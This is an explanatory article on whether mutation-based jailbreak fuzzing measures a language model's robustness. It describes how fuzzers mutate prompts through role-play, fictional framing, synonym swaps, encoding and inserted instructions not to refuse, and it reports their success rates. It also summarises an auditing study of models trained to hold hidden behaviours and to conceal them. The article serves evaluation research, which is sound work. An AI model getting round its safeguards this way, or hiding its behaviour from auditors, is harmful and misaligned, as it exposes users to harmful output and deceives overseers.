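# Does mutation-based jailbreak testing measure a model's robustness or only coverage of its own operators?

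## What are mutation testing and mutated jailbreak prompts?

Mutation testing checks how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small deliberate fault into each, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails on a copy, the tests have caught that fault. If they all pass, they have missed it, and a real fault of the same sort could also go undetected.

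People who test the safety of AI chatbots use "mutation" for a related practice. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text a user gives it (the prompt). Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. An automated tool can use fixed rules to alter a known jailbreak in hundreds of ways, send every version to a model and report how often the model complies. A low rate could mean that the model resists jailbreaks well, or only that the rules are narrow. Software researchers have had the same doubt about their own mutation testing scores for five decades.

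### One changed sign

The function below takes two numbers and returns the larger.

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

Suppose a tool replaces `>` with `!=`, which means "is not equal to". The altered copy is a mutant, and the rule behind it (swap one comparison sign for another) is a mutation operator. This mutant returns `a` whenever the two numbers differ. A test that checks that `larger(5, 2)` returns 5 misses the change, because the mutant also returns 5. A test that checks that `larger(2, 5)` returns 5 detects the change, or "kills" the mutant, because the mutant returns 2.

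The operator can put five different signs in that one place:

| Sign | `larger(5, 2)` | `larger(2, 5)` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` (original) | 5 | 5 | |
| `!=` | 5 | 2 | only the second test detects it |
| `==` | 2 | 5 | only the first test detects it |
| `<` | 2 | 2 | both tests detect it |
| `<=` | 2 | 2 | both tests detect it |
| `>=` | 5 | 5 | no test can detect it |

The mutant with `>=` differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which of them the function returns. It is an equivalent mutant: it behaves exactly like the original, so it would be unfair to count it against the tests. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

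mutation score = K / (M − E)

Here K is the number of mutants that the tests detect, M is the total number of mutants and E is the number of equivalent ones. With the first test alone, K is 3, M is 5 and E is 1, so the score is 3/4, or 75%. Adding the second test raises it to 4/4. If E were not subtracted from M, even perfect tests would score only 80%. However, no general procedure can find every equivalent mutant in larger programs.

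A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), gives a longer example using a program that converts line endings between operating systems. Seven tests kill one of four mutants, a score of 25%, or 33% once one equivalent mutant is removed. An eighth test, a file with two styles of line ending, kills another mutant and also exposes a fault in the original program, which one of the chapter's authors had been using regularly and believed correct. Mutants are useful because an undetected one points to a missing test, and that test may find a real fault.

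A full score shows only that the tests catch the kinds of mutations that were tried. If the programmer had forgotten to make `larger` reject negative numbers, the two tests above would still pass and score 100%, because swapping comparison signs doesn't imitate a missing check.

### What the score takes for granted

Mutation testing dates from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), in which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. In *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (2019), Cummings traces the idea to a paper Lipton wrote as a student and credits the 1978 article with the first full mutation system, for Fortran programs.

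A tester who finds that tests detect small planted faults needs two assumptions to conclude that the program is probably right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set them out formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either right or nearly right. If P is the program, f the function it should compute, and Φ (phi) the set of programs close to P, then either P or some program in Φ computes f.

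The tester now looks for a set of inputs on which P always gives the right answer and every program in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different answer at least once. Any answer that differs from P's on these inputs is wrong, so none of those other programs computes f, which leaves only P if the hypothesis holds.

Φ is usually far too large to try in full, so testers use only a small part of it, the mutants with a single change. They rely on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) reports that several rigorous studies support the coupling effect.

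The same researchers found the evidence on competent programmers much less settled. The 1978 article had simply asserted that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". Two early studies each examined the faults in a single project. One classed about 20% of the faults as simple, and the other about 85%. A much larger study of more than 4,000 open-source projects concluded that fixing most real bugs takes a larger change than a typical mutation operator makes. Stein and colleagues objected that this standard was too strict, since a programmer can be nearly right and still be several small changes away from a correct program.

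Stein and colleagues took 397 bugs with known fixes from five Java projects and searched for a chain of mutation operators leading from the fixed code back to each bug. If no chain exists, the operators cannot produce that bug however long the tool runs. They concluded that the hypothesis that programmers write nearly correct code seems to be true, but that common operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs. The operators mainly lacked a way to add new method calls and new blocks of code. So even if programmers' code is nearly correct, the mutants may not represent the mistakes they make. *Fault-Based Testing* states that any conclusion about a program's quality depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones.

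### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A safety-trained model is a language model whose developers have trained it to decline harmful requests, and a refusal is a reply that declines one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get round the restrictions on its output through prompting. Prompt injection instead exploits the way many applications join their own trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt, which lets an attacker slip commands into the untrusted part. When a third party plants those commands in a web page or document that the model reads, the user is often the victim.

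One explanation in the taxonomy for why rewording a request can work is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. The model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it. An attacker can create such a request by encoding the text, changing its characters, replacing or splitting sensitive words, or translating the whole prompt into a less common language. Other jailbreaks exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by giving it a role to act.

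A machine can apply most of these tricks. In an automated tool, a mutation operator is a rule, or an instruction to another language model, that turns one prompt into another. The tool starts from a seed prompt, which may be a plain harmful request or a template from a known jailbreak, and produces a mutated prompt. A campaign is one run against one model with stated seeds, operators and number of queries. These tools alter the tests and leave the model unchanged, so a mutated prompt is not a mutant, which in mutation testing is an altered version of the program run against unchanged tests.

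Testing also needs a judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another model, to decide whether an attack worked. In the formal definition in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, an attacker turns a harmful prompt P into a new prompt T(P). The judge then compares the model's response with P rather than T(P), because the new wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

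The choice of judge can determine whether a jailbreak counts as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models and scored the responses in three ways. Attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model judged the same kind of attack with detailed scoring instructions. A keyword judge typically counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so a garbled or useless reply can pass for a harmful one.

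The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful or, in many studies, the share of harmful goals that at least one attack achieved. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a campaign tests 50 harmful goals with 10 mutated prompts each. If 25 of the 500 prompts succeed, the rate per attack is 5%. If those 25 successes cover 20 different goals, the rate per goal is 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that it is often unclear how published studies computed their rates.

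### The average and the worst case

An attack success rate (ASR) counted per attack is an average over the prompts tried, whereas robustness is about the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning in general, pairing accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance.

The difference matters because attackers do not pick prompts at random. If one mutated prompt in a thousand succeeds, the ASR is 0.1%, but an attacker who has found that prompt will keep using it.

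A worst-case measure of robustness also needs limits on the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore cannot protect a model against every possible prompt. A more useful measure is how well the model withstands the strongest attacker of a stated class, with stated access to the model and a stated budget of time, money and queries.

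A campaign sees only part of what such an attacker could do. Its reachable set consists of the prompts that the tool can produce from its seeds and operators within its budget, and one run usually tries a fraction of them. If the class of attackers is wide enough to include anyone running the same tool, then

worst case among tried prompts ≤ worst case in the reachable set ≤ worst case for the class of attackers

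where each term is the highest chance of success that any attack in the set has. The inequalities run in one direction only. A genuine success proves that the model is vulnerable, and Chouldechova and colleagues accordingly describe much red teaming (organised attempts to find a system's flaws by attacking it) as a kind of existence proof. A run of refusals puts no ceiling on the last term.

Refusals do not fully determine the first term either. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer later. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models can both refuse a request, and so earn the same attack success rate (ASR), while one is much more likely to produce something harmful on another try. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each request without changing its wording, the ASR was 50%,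 as scored by their model judge.

Repeating each prompt would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't test attack methods the tool doesn't use. An attacker with access to a model's internal workings can search mathematically for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and such strings sometimes work on other models. Another attacker can start with harmless questions and approach the goal over a long conversation. A tool that only encodes or translates single prompts will produce neither attack, however many queries it sends.

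Software testers generalize from artificial faults to real ones by assuming that real faults lie close to correct programs and that tests that catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. An attacker on a language model has no reason to stay close to the seed prompts, and it is an open question whether a model that refuses simple alterations of them will refuse anything else. A model that refuses every mutated prompt in a campaign may therefore not resist an attacker who uses other methods.

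## How do mutation-based generators make and choose prompts?

The prompts a campaign tries depend on its operators and on how the tool chooses which prompt to alter next. Most tools borrow their procedure from fuzzing, a software testing technique that dates from 1990. A fuzzer runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also keep any input that makes the program run new parts of its code, and alter that input again. A language model does not crash, and an outsider cannot see how it processes a prompt internally, so a tool that fuzzes a chatbot has to use the judge's verdicts to choose which prompts to alter.

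### The fuzzing loop

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, describe a tool that later researchers have extended and used as a yardstick. It first came out in 2023 as GPTFuzzer, and other researchers still use that name. It works on templates, which are jailbreak texts with a gap for a harmful question, and it repeats the same steps until it runs out of queries:

1. The tool starts with a seed pool, here 77 templates written by people.
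2. It selects one template from the pool.
3. It picks one of five operators at random and has a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) rewrite the template accordingly.
4. It puts a harmful question in the gap and sends the result to the target model.
5. A judge, in this case a small classifier trained on hand-labelled responses, decides whether the reply is harmful.
6. If it is, the new template joins the pool and the tool can alter it again. If not, the tool discards it.

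Each operator is an instruction to the rewriting model. "Generate" means write a new template in the same style with different content, "crossover" means blend two templates, "expand" means add text at the beginning, "shorten" means condense the template, and "rephrase" means reword every sentence. Yu and colleagues set the rewriting model to choose its words partly at random, so the same instruction produces different text each time.

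The test used 100 questions on which all 77 original templates failed against both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. With up to 500 queries per question, the tool found a working template for about 97 of the questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90 on Llama 2.

### How the tool picks a template

Picking templates at random uses most queries on poor ones. Favouring templates that have already worked is more efficient, but nearly all new templates then derive from a few earlier ones. Yu and colleagues tried to be efficient without losing variety by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, which balances repeating what has worked against trying what is new.

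The tool arranges its templates as a tree, in which each mutated template hangs from the one it came from. Every template has a score:

score = r/n + √(2 ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of times the search has visited the template, r is the total reward from those visits, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the average reward, and the second is large for templates the search has rarely visited. If the parent has 200 visits, a template with 100 visits and an average reward of 0.5 scores 0.83. A template with 4 visits and no success scores 1.63, so the search tries that one next and moves on once it has had about 16 visits without success.

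Even with this bonus for neglected templates, ordinary tree search kept returning to a few seeds. It always follows the highest scores down to a template with no descendants, so it never again alters a good template that already has some. It also follows a successful line deeper and deeper. Yu and colleagues therefore gave the search a 10% chance, at each step down, of stopping and altering the template it has reached. They also reduced the reward for a success by 0.1 for each level of depth, down to a minimum of 0.2.

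On Llama 2, with 50,000 queries, the five best templates from this modified search together succeeded on 85.0% of the questions. The figure was 81.7% for a simpler scoring rule without a tree, 78.4% for ordinary tree search, and 55.5% for random selection. Most of the gain over random selection came from favouring templates that had already succeeded. The correction for variety added 3.3 points to the simpler rule's result, which is close to the standard deviation of the modified search's results across runs (3.6 points).

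### What later tools changed

Published templates become less effective once developers train models to refuse them. In *JBFuzz*, Gohil (2025) had a chatbot write new seed templates on two themes that had made older ones successful. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) used no seed templates in *Effective and Evasive Fuzz Testing-Driven Jailbreaking Attacks against LLMs*. Their tool, which they published in 2025 as *PAPILLON*, starts with an empty pool and tries each harmful question up to five times. It adds templates that work to the pool and adapts them to the remaining questions.

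PAPILLON's operators take both the template and the harmful question as input, whereas GPTFuzzer's take only the template. One uses the question to write a role for the model to play, another uses it to write a fictional setting, and a third adds opening sentences to a template that has already worked. With the role-play operator alone, Gong and colleagues reached an ASR of 34% on GPT-4 at 100 queries per question. Adding the fictional settings raised it to 46%, and adding the third operator raised it to 80%. With all three operators, the ASR was no higher at 150 queries (78%).

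Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) found GPTFuzzer's search space "quite limited" and doubled the number of operators to ten in *TurboFuzzLLM*. Two of the new operators insert fixed text, such as instructions not to use common refusal phrases. The other three have a language model write new text, in two cases by imitating templates that have already succeeded. The tool also learns which operators suit which seed and stops testing templates early if they seem useless. It drops each question once it has an answer, because GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same easy questions.

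On GPT-4o, with 4,000 queries for 200 questions, GPTFuzzer had an attack success rate of 28% and TurboFuzzLLM 98%. Giving GPTFuzzer five times as many queries raised its rate to 69%, closing a little over half the gap. The new operators in TurboFuzzLLM account for only part of the difference. It reached 54% without them, and 31% with them but without its rule for stopping early. A tester with only GPTFuzzer and 4,000 queries would have concluded that GPT-4o withstood most attacks.

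Gohil's JBFuzz instead uses a very simple mutation. It replaces each word of a template with a synonym with a probability of 25%, which is over 400 times faster than asking a language model for a rewrite. It saves successful prompts but does not return them to the pool, so every mutated prompt is one mutation away from a seed. On Gemini 2.0, 97% of all attempts succeeded. Since nearly every variant worked, the success was probably due mostly to the seeds.

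In 2026 the aim shifted to using very few queries. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, argue that most random changes are wasted because only a few words in a prompt trigger the refusal. Their tool, TriageFuzz, has no access to the target's internals, so it measures how much each word contributes to refusal in an open model instead. This works because different models tend to refuse the same prompts. A second model then groups the most important words into one to three phrases and rewrites those, changing the rest only to keep the text fluent. If no version succeeds, TriageFuzz estimates how close each one came and gives the closest more of the next round's mutations, whereas GPTFuzzer would discard those failures.

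| Tool and source | Date | Target model | Query budget | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues | August 2024 (history) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 500 per question | 97% |
| | | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 500 per question | 90% |
| PAPILLON, Gong and colleagues | September 2024 (history) | GPT-4 | 100 per question | 80% |
| | | Gemini-Pro | 100 per question | 74% |
| | | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 per question | 58% |
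| TurboFuzzLLM, Goel and colleagues | February 2025 | GPT-4o | 4,000 for 200 questions | 98% |
| JBFuzz, Gohil | March 2025 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 | 1,000 for 100 questions | 100% each |
| | | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 for 100 questions | 91% |
| TriageFuzz, Chen and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-4o | 25 per question | 84% |
| | | Llama-3-8B | 25 per question | 88% |

All these rates are percentages of harmful questions, not of individual prompts. They can't be used to rank the tools, because each study chose its own questions, judge and budget. For example, GPTFuzzer's rate on Llama 2 is 90% in its creators' test but 38% in a test by Gong and colleagues, who used a different judge and allowed it a fifth as many queries. The rates are also weak evidence about current models, because even the 2026 study attacked models from 2024 or earlier.

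### The reachable set

A tool's reachable set depends on its seeds, its operators and the number of times it alters a prompt. Let S be the set of seeds, O the set of operators, and k the largest number of operators that the tool applies in a row. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection*, write a single mutation as a function that turns one prompt into the next. Chaining such functions gives the reachable set:

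R(S, O, k) = { mⱼ(… m₂(m₁(s)) …) : s in S, every m in O, 0 ≤ j ≤ k }

Take 10 seeds, 5 operators that always give the same output for the same input, and a depth of 3. There are 10 seeds, 50 prompts one step away, 250 at two steps and 1,250 at three, so the set has at most

10 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 1,560 prompts.

The actual number of distinct prompts is usually lower, since different sequences of mutations can produce the same prompt. For example, an operator that capitalizes a text changes nothing the second time. But an operator that blends two prompts increases the number, because 10 seeds already form 90 ordered pairs.

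The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with depth, so *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) concludes that trying every combination is infeasible. At depth 10, the same seeds and operators allow up to 122 million prompts. A campaign of 4,000 queries could cover every prompt up to depth 3, but only about 0.003% of those at depth 10.

A tool may also discard prompts it has already made. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied seven operators to 97 harmful requests and rejected results that were ungrammatical, too far from the original request or too close to it. To save money, they then kept only prompts that differed enough from one another. A loose threshold left 11,081 prompts covering all 97 requests. The stricter one they chose left 1,849, with none from 10 of the requests.

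An operator can produce a huge number of prompts that differ very little. If a template has 200 words that each have one synonym, JBFuzz's operator can produce 2²⁰⁰ versions of it, but they all have the same story in the same order, and none is an encoded message, a translation or the start of a long conversation. Adding a different kind of operator may increase variety more than any number of extra synonyms. When Ren and colleagues tested the Chinese model DeepSeek, the tool had a mean success rate of 18.9% when it could use both operators that reword the prompt and operators that disguise its characters. In relative terms, that was 12.5% higher than with rewording alone and 5.6% higher than with disguised characters alone.

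### Can a language model write anything?

The count of 1,560 assumed that each operator has a fixed output. GPTFuzzer's operators don't, because a language model carries them out, and it gives almost every possible next word at least a tiny probability. So "rephrase this template" could, in principle, produce almost any text. On this view, the reachable set contains nearly any single prompt an attacker could send, and there is no need to worry that the operators are too narrow.

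The objection is right about what the tool can produce, but a campaign tests only what the tool does produce. Suppose each mutated prompt has a probability q of being of a certain kind, say a request hidden in a cipher. The chance that at least one such prompt appears in N independent tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in a million, 4,000 tries have a 0.4% chance of producing that kind of prompt at least once. For an even chance, q must be about one in 5,800. If such prompts work only one time in ten, q must be about one in 580 for an even chance of a success. A kind of attack is therefore out of reach in practice when its q is well below a threshold that depends on the number of tries.

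A test by Goel and colleagues supports this. When they removed the operator that inserts fixed instructions not to refuse, TurboFuzzLLM's attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 69%. Eight of the nine remaining operators were instructions to a language model, which could in principle have written the same sentences but evidently did not do so often enough to make up for the loss.

Selecting prompts that succeed narrows the output further. Suppose a tool writes equal numbers of two kinds of prompt, one of which succeeds 20% of the time and the other 2%. If the tool builds only on its successes and new prompts resemble their parents, the first kind makes up about 91% of the next generation and 99% of the one after. The second kind still exposes a real weakness in the model, but the tool has almost stopped testing it. GPTFuzzer slows this process by keeping the original seeds in its pool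 and giving less reward to successes that are many mutations away from a seed.

Tools can narrow their choice of operators in the same way. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes a tool with five operators. 80% of the time, it reuses the operator that has done best so far on the seed's category, and otherwise it picks one of the five at random. As long as one operator stays ahead, each of the others has a 4% chance of being picked at each step. A run lasts at most five steps, and the chance that a particular one of those four goes unused in all five is 0.96⁵, or 82%. TriageFuzz can cut off a whole line of prompts by no longer mutating those with high refusal scores.

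This suits an attacker, but a tester who wants to know how a model handles many kinds of prompt has reason to choose differently. Best-of-N sampling draws many random variants of a request without building on earlier successes, and some generators work through a list of techniques. Moshood and colleagues kept the loop but ignored the target's answers while generating prompts. Their tool chose prompts and operators at random and returned every acceptable result to the pool, so the final 1,836 mutated prompts were the same for both targets, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated judges flagged 312 of the 3,672 replies as harmful answers to requests the model had originally refused. The researchers confirmed 19 of these, about 0.5% of all replies, and an attacker would return the prompts behind them to the pool for further mutation.

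## Is a refused prompt like a killed mutant?

Mutation testing evaluates the tests, whereas a jailbreak generator is a kind of fuzzer that evaluates the model. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) makes this distinction when it contrasts its own work, which alters software built from language models, with research that alters prompts.

Even so, a model that refuses a mutated prompt looks a little like a test suite that kills a mutant. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) found that researchers applying mutation testing to machine learning often did not clearly distinguish the program from the test, and asked them to state which was which. Jailbreak testing allows two ways to assign these roles, and they produce different scores.

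### Two scores from one table

Suppose the model's safeguards play the test suite and the mutated prompts play the mutants. A refusal is then a kill, and the refusal rate takes the place of the mutation score:

refusal rate = R / (N − I)

Here N is the number of mutated prompts, I is the number of invalid ones (those that no longer contain a harmful request), and R is the number of valid ones that the model refuses.

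Now suppose the prompts play the test suite. The tester makes several copies of the model, weakens each in one known way, and sends the same prompts to the original and to every copy. These copies are the mutants. A prompt exposes a copy if the original refuses it and the copy complies, which gives what may be called an exposure score:

exposure score = X / (W − E)

W is the number of weakened copies, E is the number of those that behave exactly like the original, and X is the number that at least one prompt exposes.

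In the invented example below, all four prompts are valid and every copy differs from the original.

| Model | Prompt A (reworded) | Prompt B (reworded) | Prompt C (role-play) | Prompt D (fictional setting) | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | |
| Copy weakened against rewording | complies | complies | refuses | complies | yes |
| Copy weakened against role-play | refuses | refuses | complies | complies | yes |
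| Copy weakened against translation | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | no |
| Copy weakened against long conversations | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | no |

The refusal rate uses only the row for the original, which refuses three of the four prompts, so the rate is 75%. The exposure score also uses the other rows. The prompts expose two of the four copies, so the score is 50%. Prompt D exposes none of the copies because the original complies with it too.

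If the tester adds 96 more rewordings and the original refuses them all, the refusal rate rises to 99%. The exposure score stays at 50% because the rewordings reveal only a weakness that prompts A and B already revealed. If the tester instead adds one translated prompt that is refused by the original but answered by the copy weakened against translation, the refusal rate rises only to 80%, but the exposure score rises to 75%.

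The refusal rate is useful for comparing two models, or two versions of one model, on the same prompts. A prompt that gets through also points to a gap in the safeguards, much as a surviving mutant points to a missing test. But testers can't use the rate to judge the prompts, because strong safeguards and weak prompts both push it towards 100%. They can use the exposure score for this, because they know which weaknesses exist and can count the ones the prompts miss.

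A high exposure score also makes refusals by the original more informative. If a set of prompts exposes nearly every weakened copy and the original refuses all of them, the original probably lacks weaknesses of the planted kinds. Extending that conclusion to other kinds of weakness requires an assumption like the coupling effect. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing software agents built on language models, includes a theorem that a test suite's mutation score sets a minimum for its chance of detecting a real fault, but the theorem assumes the coupling effect.

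### Planted faults as a test for fuzzers

Software researchers have already graded fuzzers this way. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) compared four popular fuzzers on seven test programs. They planted 141,278 faults using 31 mutation operators, which were based partly on common programming errors and partly on known kinds of security flaw.

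Each fuzzer first ran for 48 hours on the unaltered program, and the researchers tried the resulting inputs on the mutants. A mutant counted as killed if an input crashed it but not the original program. The fuzzer then had another hour to attack the mutants that survived. To save time, the researchers combined many mutations in one copy of the program when the mutations were unlikely to interfere with one another. Even so, the comparison took about 16 years of processor time.

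The best fuzzer, AFL++, detected 8.8% of the mutants and the worst 7.5%. All four together detected 13,053, or 9.2%. Görz and colleagues had deliberately chosen programs that did not crash during 48 hours of fuzzing, so each program started with a clean record, like a model that refuses every prompt in a campaign. Yet fuzzing missed more than nine in ten of the faults planted in those programs. They put more weight on the comparison between fuzzers than on the absolute figures, because some mutants are equivalent to the original program and others are extremely hard to trigger.

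AFL++ missed most mutants because its inputs never ran the altered code. It reached 30.9% of the mutations and detected 28.3% of those. The researchers then examined 100 mutants that were still undetected after a further 24 hours of fuzzing. They judged that 11 were equivalent to the original program, 5 could cause a crash, and 84 changed what the program did but would probably never crash it. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss those 84 even with the right input. A red-team campaign can fail in the same two ways, because no prompt reaches the weakness or because the judge does not recognise the harmful reply.

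Running several fuzzers helped very little. AFL++ alone found 94.9% of the mutants that any of the four found, and the most useful second fuzzer added 3.2 percentage points. A tester who runs three jailbreak tools with similar operators may likewise gain less from the second and third than from the first.

To check that the planted faults resembled real ones, Görz and colleagues took 100 recent security flaws that programmers had fixed and found that their operators could reintroduce 71. The operators could not reintroduce the other 29, for example because a fix had deleted code that no operator could restore.

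### Mutants of neural networks

Researchers began planting faults in neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models, in 2018. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built *DeepMutation* to grade the images that developers use to test image classifiers. Eight of its operators alter the training data or the training program, for example by mislabeling some images or removing a layer of the network, and the tool then trains a new network. Eight more alter a network that is already trained.

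The ordinary mutation score did not work well because almost any large set of test images would kill almost every mutant, since a mutant nearly always gets at least one image wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore counted the classes of image in which each mutant made errors. If a classifier recognises ten digits, and the test images reveal errors on two digits in one mutant and five in another, the score is (2 + 5) / (2 × 10), or 35%. They also discarded mutants that made too many errors. A campaign with thousands of prompts could have the same problem, since a badly weakened model will answer at least one of them.

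Ma and colleagues did not intend their operators to imitate human mistakes. A later tool, DeepCrime (2021), took its operators from real faults, such as missing data or a badly chosen learning rate. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) traces DeepCrime's 24 operators to 793 real faults, but points out that the tool makes one change at a time, whereas real faults can combine several. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), DeepCrime calculates a score for each operator and averages the scores, so an operator that produces many mutants does not dominate. The tool is still in use, and *TensorMutation* (2026) relies on 11 of its operators.

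For several years, no one compared the realism of the two methods. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) took 86 real bugs with known fixes and made mutants from the fixed versions. They measured how likely an input that kills a mutant is to also detect the real bug. Mutants made before training did better than those made by altering a trained network on 56 of the 86 bugs. The typical likelihood was about 0.60 for the best operators applied before training and about 0.50 for the best operator that alters a trained network.

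More realistic mutants take longer to make. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that altering a trained network is about 150 times faster than retraining it. If their own result carries over to language models, a tester who weakens a model by editing its internal numbers will get mutants quickly, but they will be poorer stand-ins for real weaknesses.

### Language models with planted weaknesses

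Developers of red-teaming tools usually grade them by the weaknesses they find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures, including the number of weaknesses found per unit of time, the number of threat categories they fall into and their novelty. None of these measures is the share of a model's weaknesses that the tool finds, because nobody knows how many weaknesses an ordinary model has.

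In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, using models whose hidden behaviours they already knew. They trained each of 56 copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained the copies not to admit it. Another language model investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour after each investigation.

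With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which has a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Another tool, Petri, expands written instructions into long test conversations. Summaries of these conversations lowered the investigator's success to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits to its default instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The effect varied greatly by behaviour. Petri raised detection of excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but detection of a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Testing with planted behaviours showed how narrow Petri's instructions were, which its findings on an ordinary model could not have shown.

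The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of copy, which had been trained on documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had been trained on example conversations and given stronger training to conceal the behaviour. An exposure score therefore depends on both the prompts and the planted weaknesses, and a tester could raise it by planting weaknesses that are easier to find. AuditBench also grades whole investigations rather than fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, and most of its behaviours have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

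Kahani and Bagherzadeh graded fixed sets of tests, but they altered the rules around the model, not the model itself. They studied software in which several agents divide up a task and each may use only certain tools. Their 1,084 mutants included copies with a missing handoff between agents or a relaxed prohibition. In 177 of the mutants, an agent could make a tool call that the original forbade.

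Three test suites that imitated common practice detected between 40% and 56% of these 177. A suite with a test for every rule detected all of them, as its design guaranteed. The ordinary suites missed so many because relaxing a prohibition doesn't stop anything from working, so a test detects the change only if it happens to lead an agent into the forbidden call. Similarly, weakening a chatbot's safeguard leaves ordinary conversations unchanged.

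Many weakened language models already exist. *TamperBench* (2026) runs standard safety tests on models after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or other tampering. It does this to measure how well safeguards survive, but the same grid of models and prompts could also provide an exposure score. The tester would have to leave out any copy that had lost all its safeguards, because it would answer even a plain harmful request and the crudest set of prompts would expose it.

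### Where the comparisons fail

An attacker tries to get past a model's safeguards and can use each refusal to decide what to try next, whereas a programmer who types the wrong sign is not trying to get past the tests. A refusal rate does not reflect this ability to adapt.

Exposure scores have a related problem, because a set of prompts could expose most planted weaknesses and still find few of the real ones in a released model. Developers fix the weaknesses that their own red-team prompts reveal, so the ones that remain tend to be those that such prompts miss. Görz and colleagues describe this bias in collections of known software bugs, which lack the bugs that a popular fuzzer helped programmers remove before release.

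Randomness in the models' responses complicates both scores. Suppose the original complies with a prompt 2% of the time and a weakened copy 10% of the time. If the tester sends the prompt once to each, there is about a 10% chance that only the copy complies, and about a 2% chance that only the original does, which would make the weakened copy look safer.

*AgentAssay* deals with this by counting a mutant as killed only if the test's overall verdict changes, the pass rate changes by a statistically significant amount, or the distribution of outputs shifts. By its formula, a tester comparing one copy with the original on one prompt needs about 147 runs of each model to detect the difference between 2% and 10% nine times out of ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 100 prompts and a 5% risk on each, the tester would almost certainly count a copy identical to the original as killed on at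 least one prompt, unless the threshold were stricter.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used a rule that needs less computation: they ran each test three times and counted a kill if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. This works for changes that appear in most runs, but a copy that misbehaves in 10% of runs would meet the rule only 2.8% of the time. An attacker who can send the same prompt repeatedly could easily exploit that copy.

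Making the copies adds randomness too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning led to surprisingly large differences in safety results. A tester would need several copies with each weakness to separate the effect of the weakness from chance. A small change to a model is also hard to define. Panichella and Liem observe that training twice on the same data can produce quite different models, even though nobody has introduced a fault.

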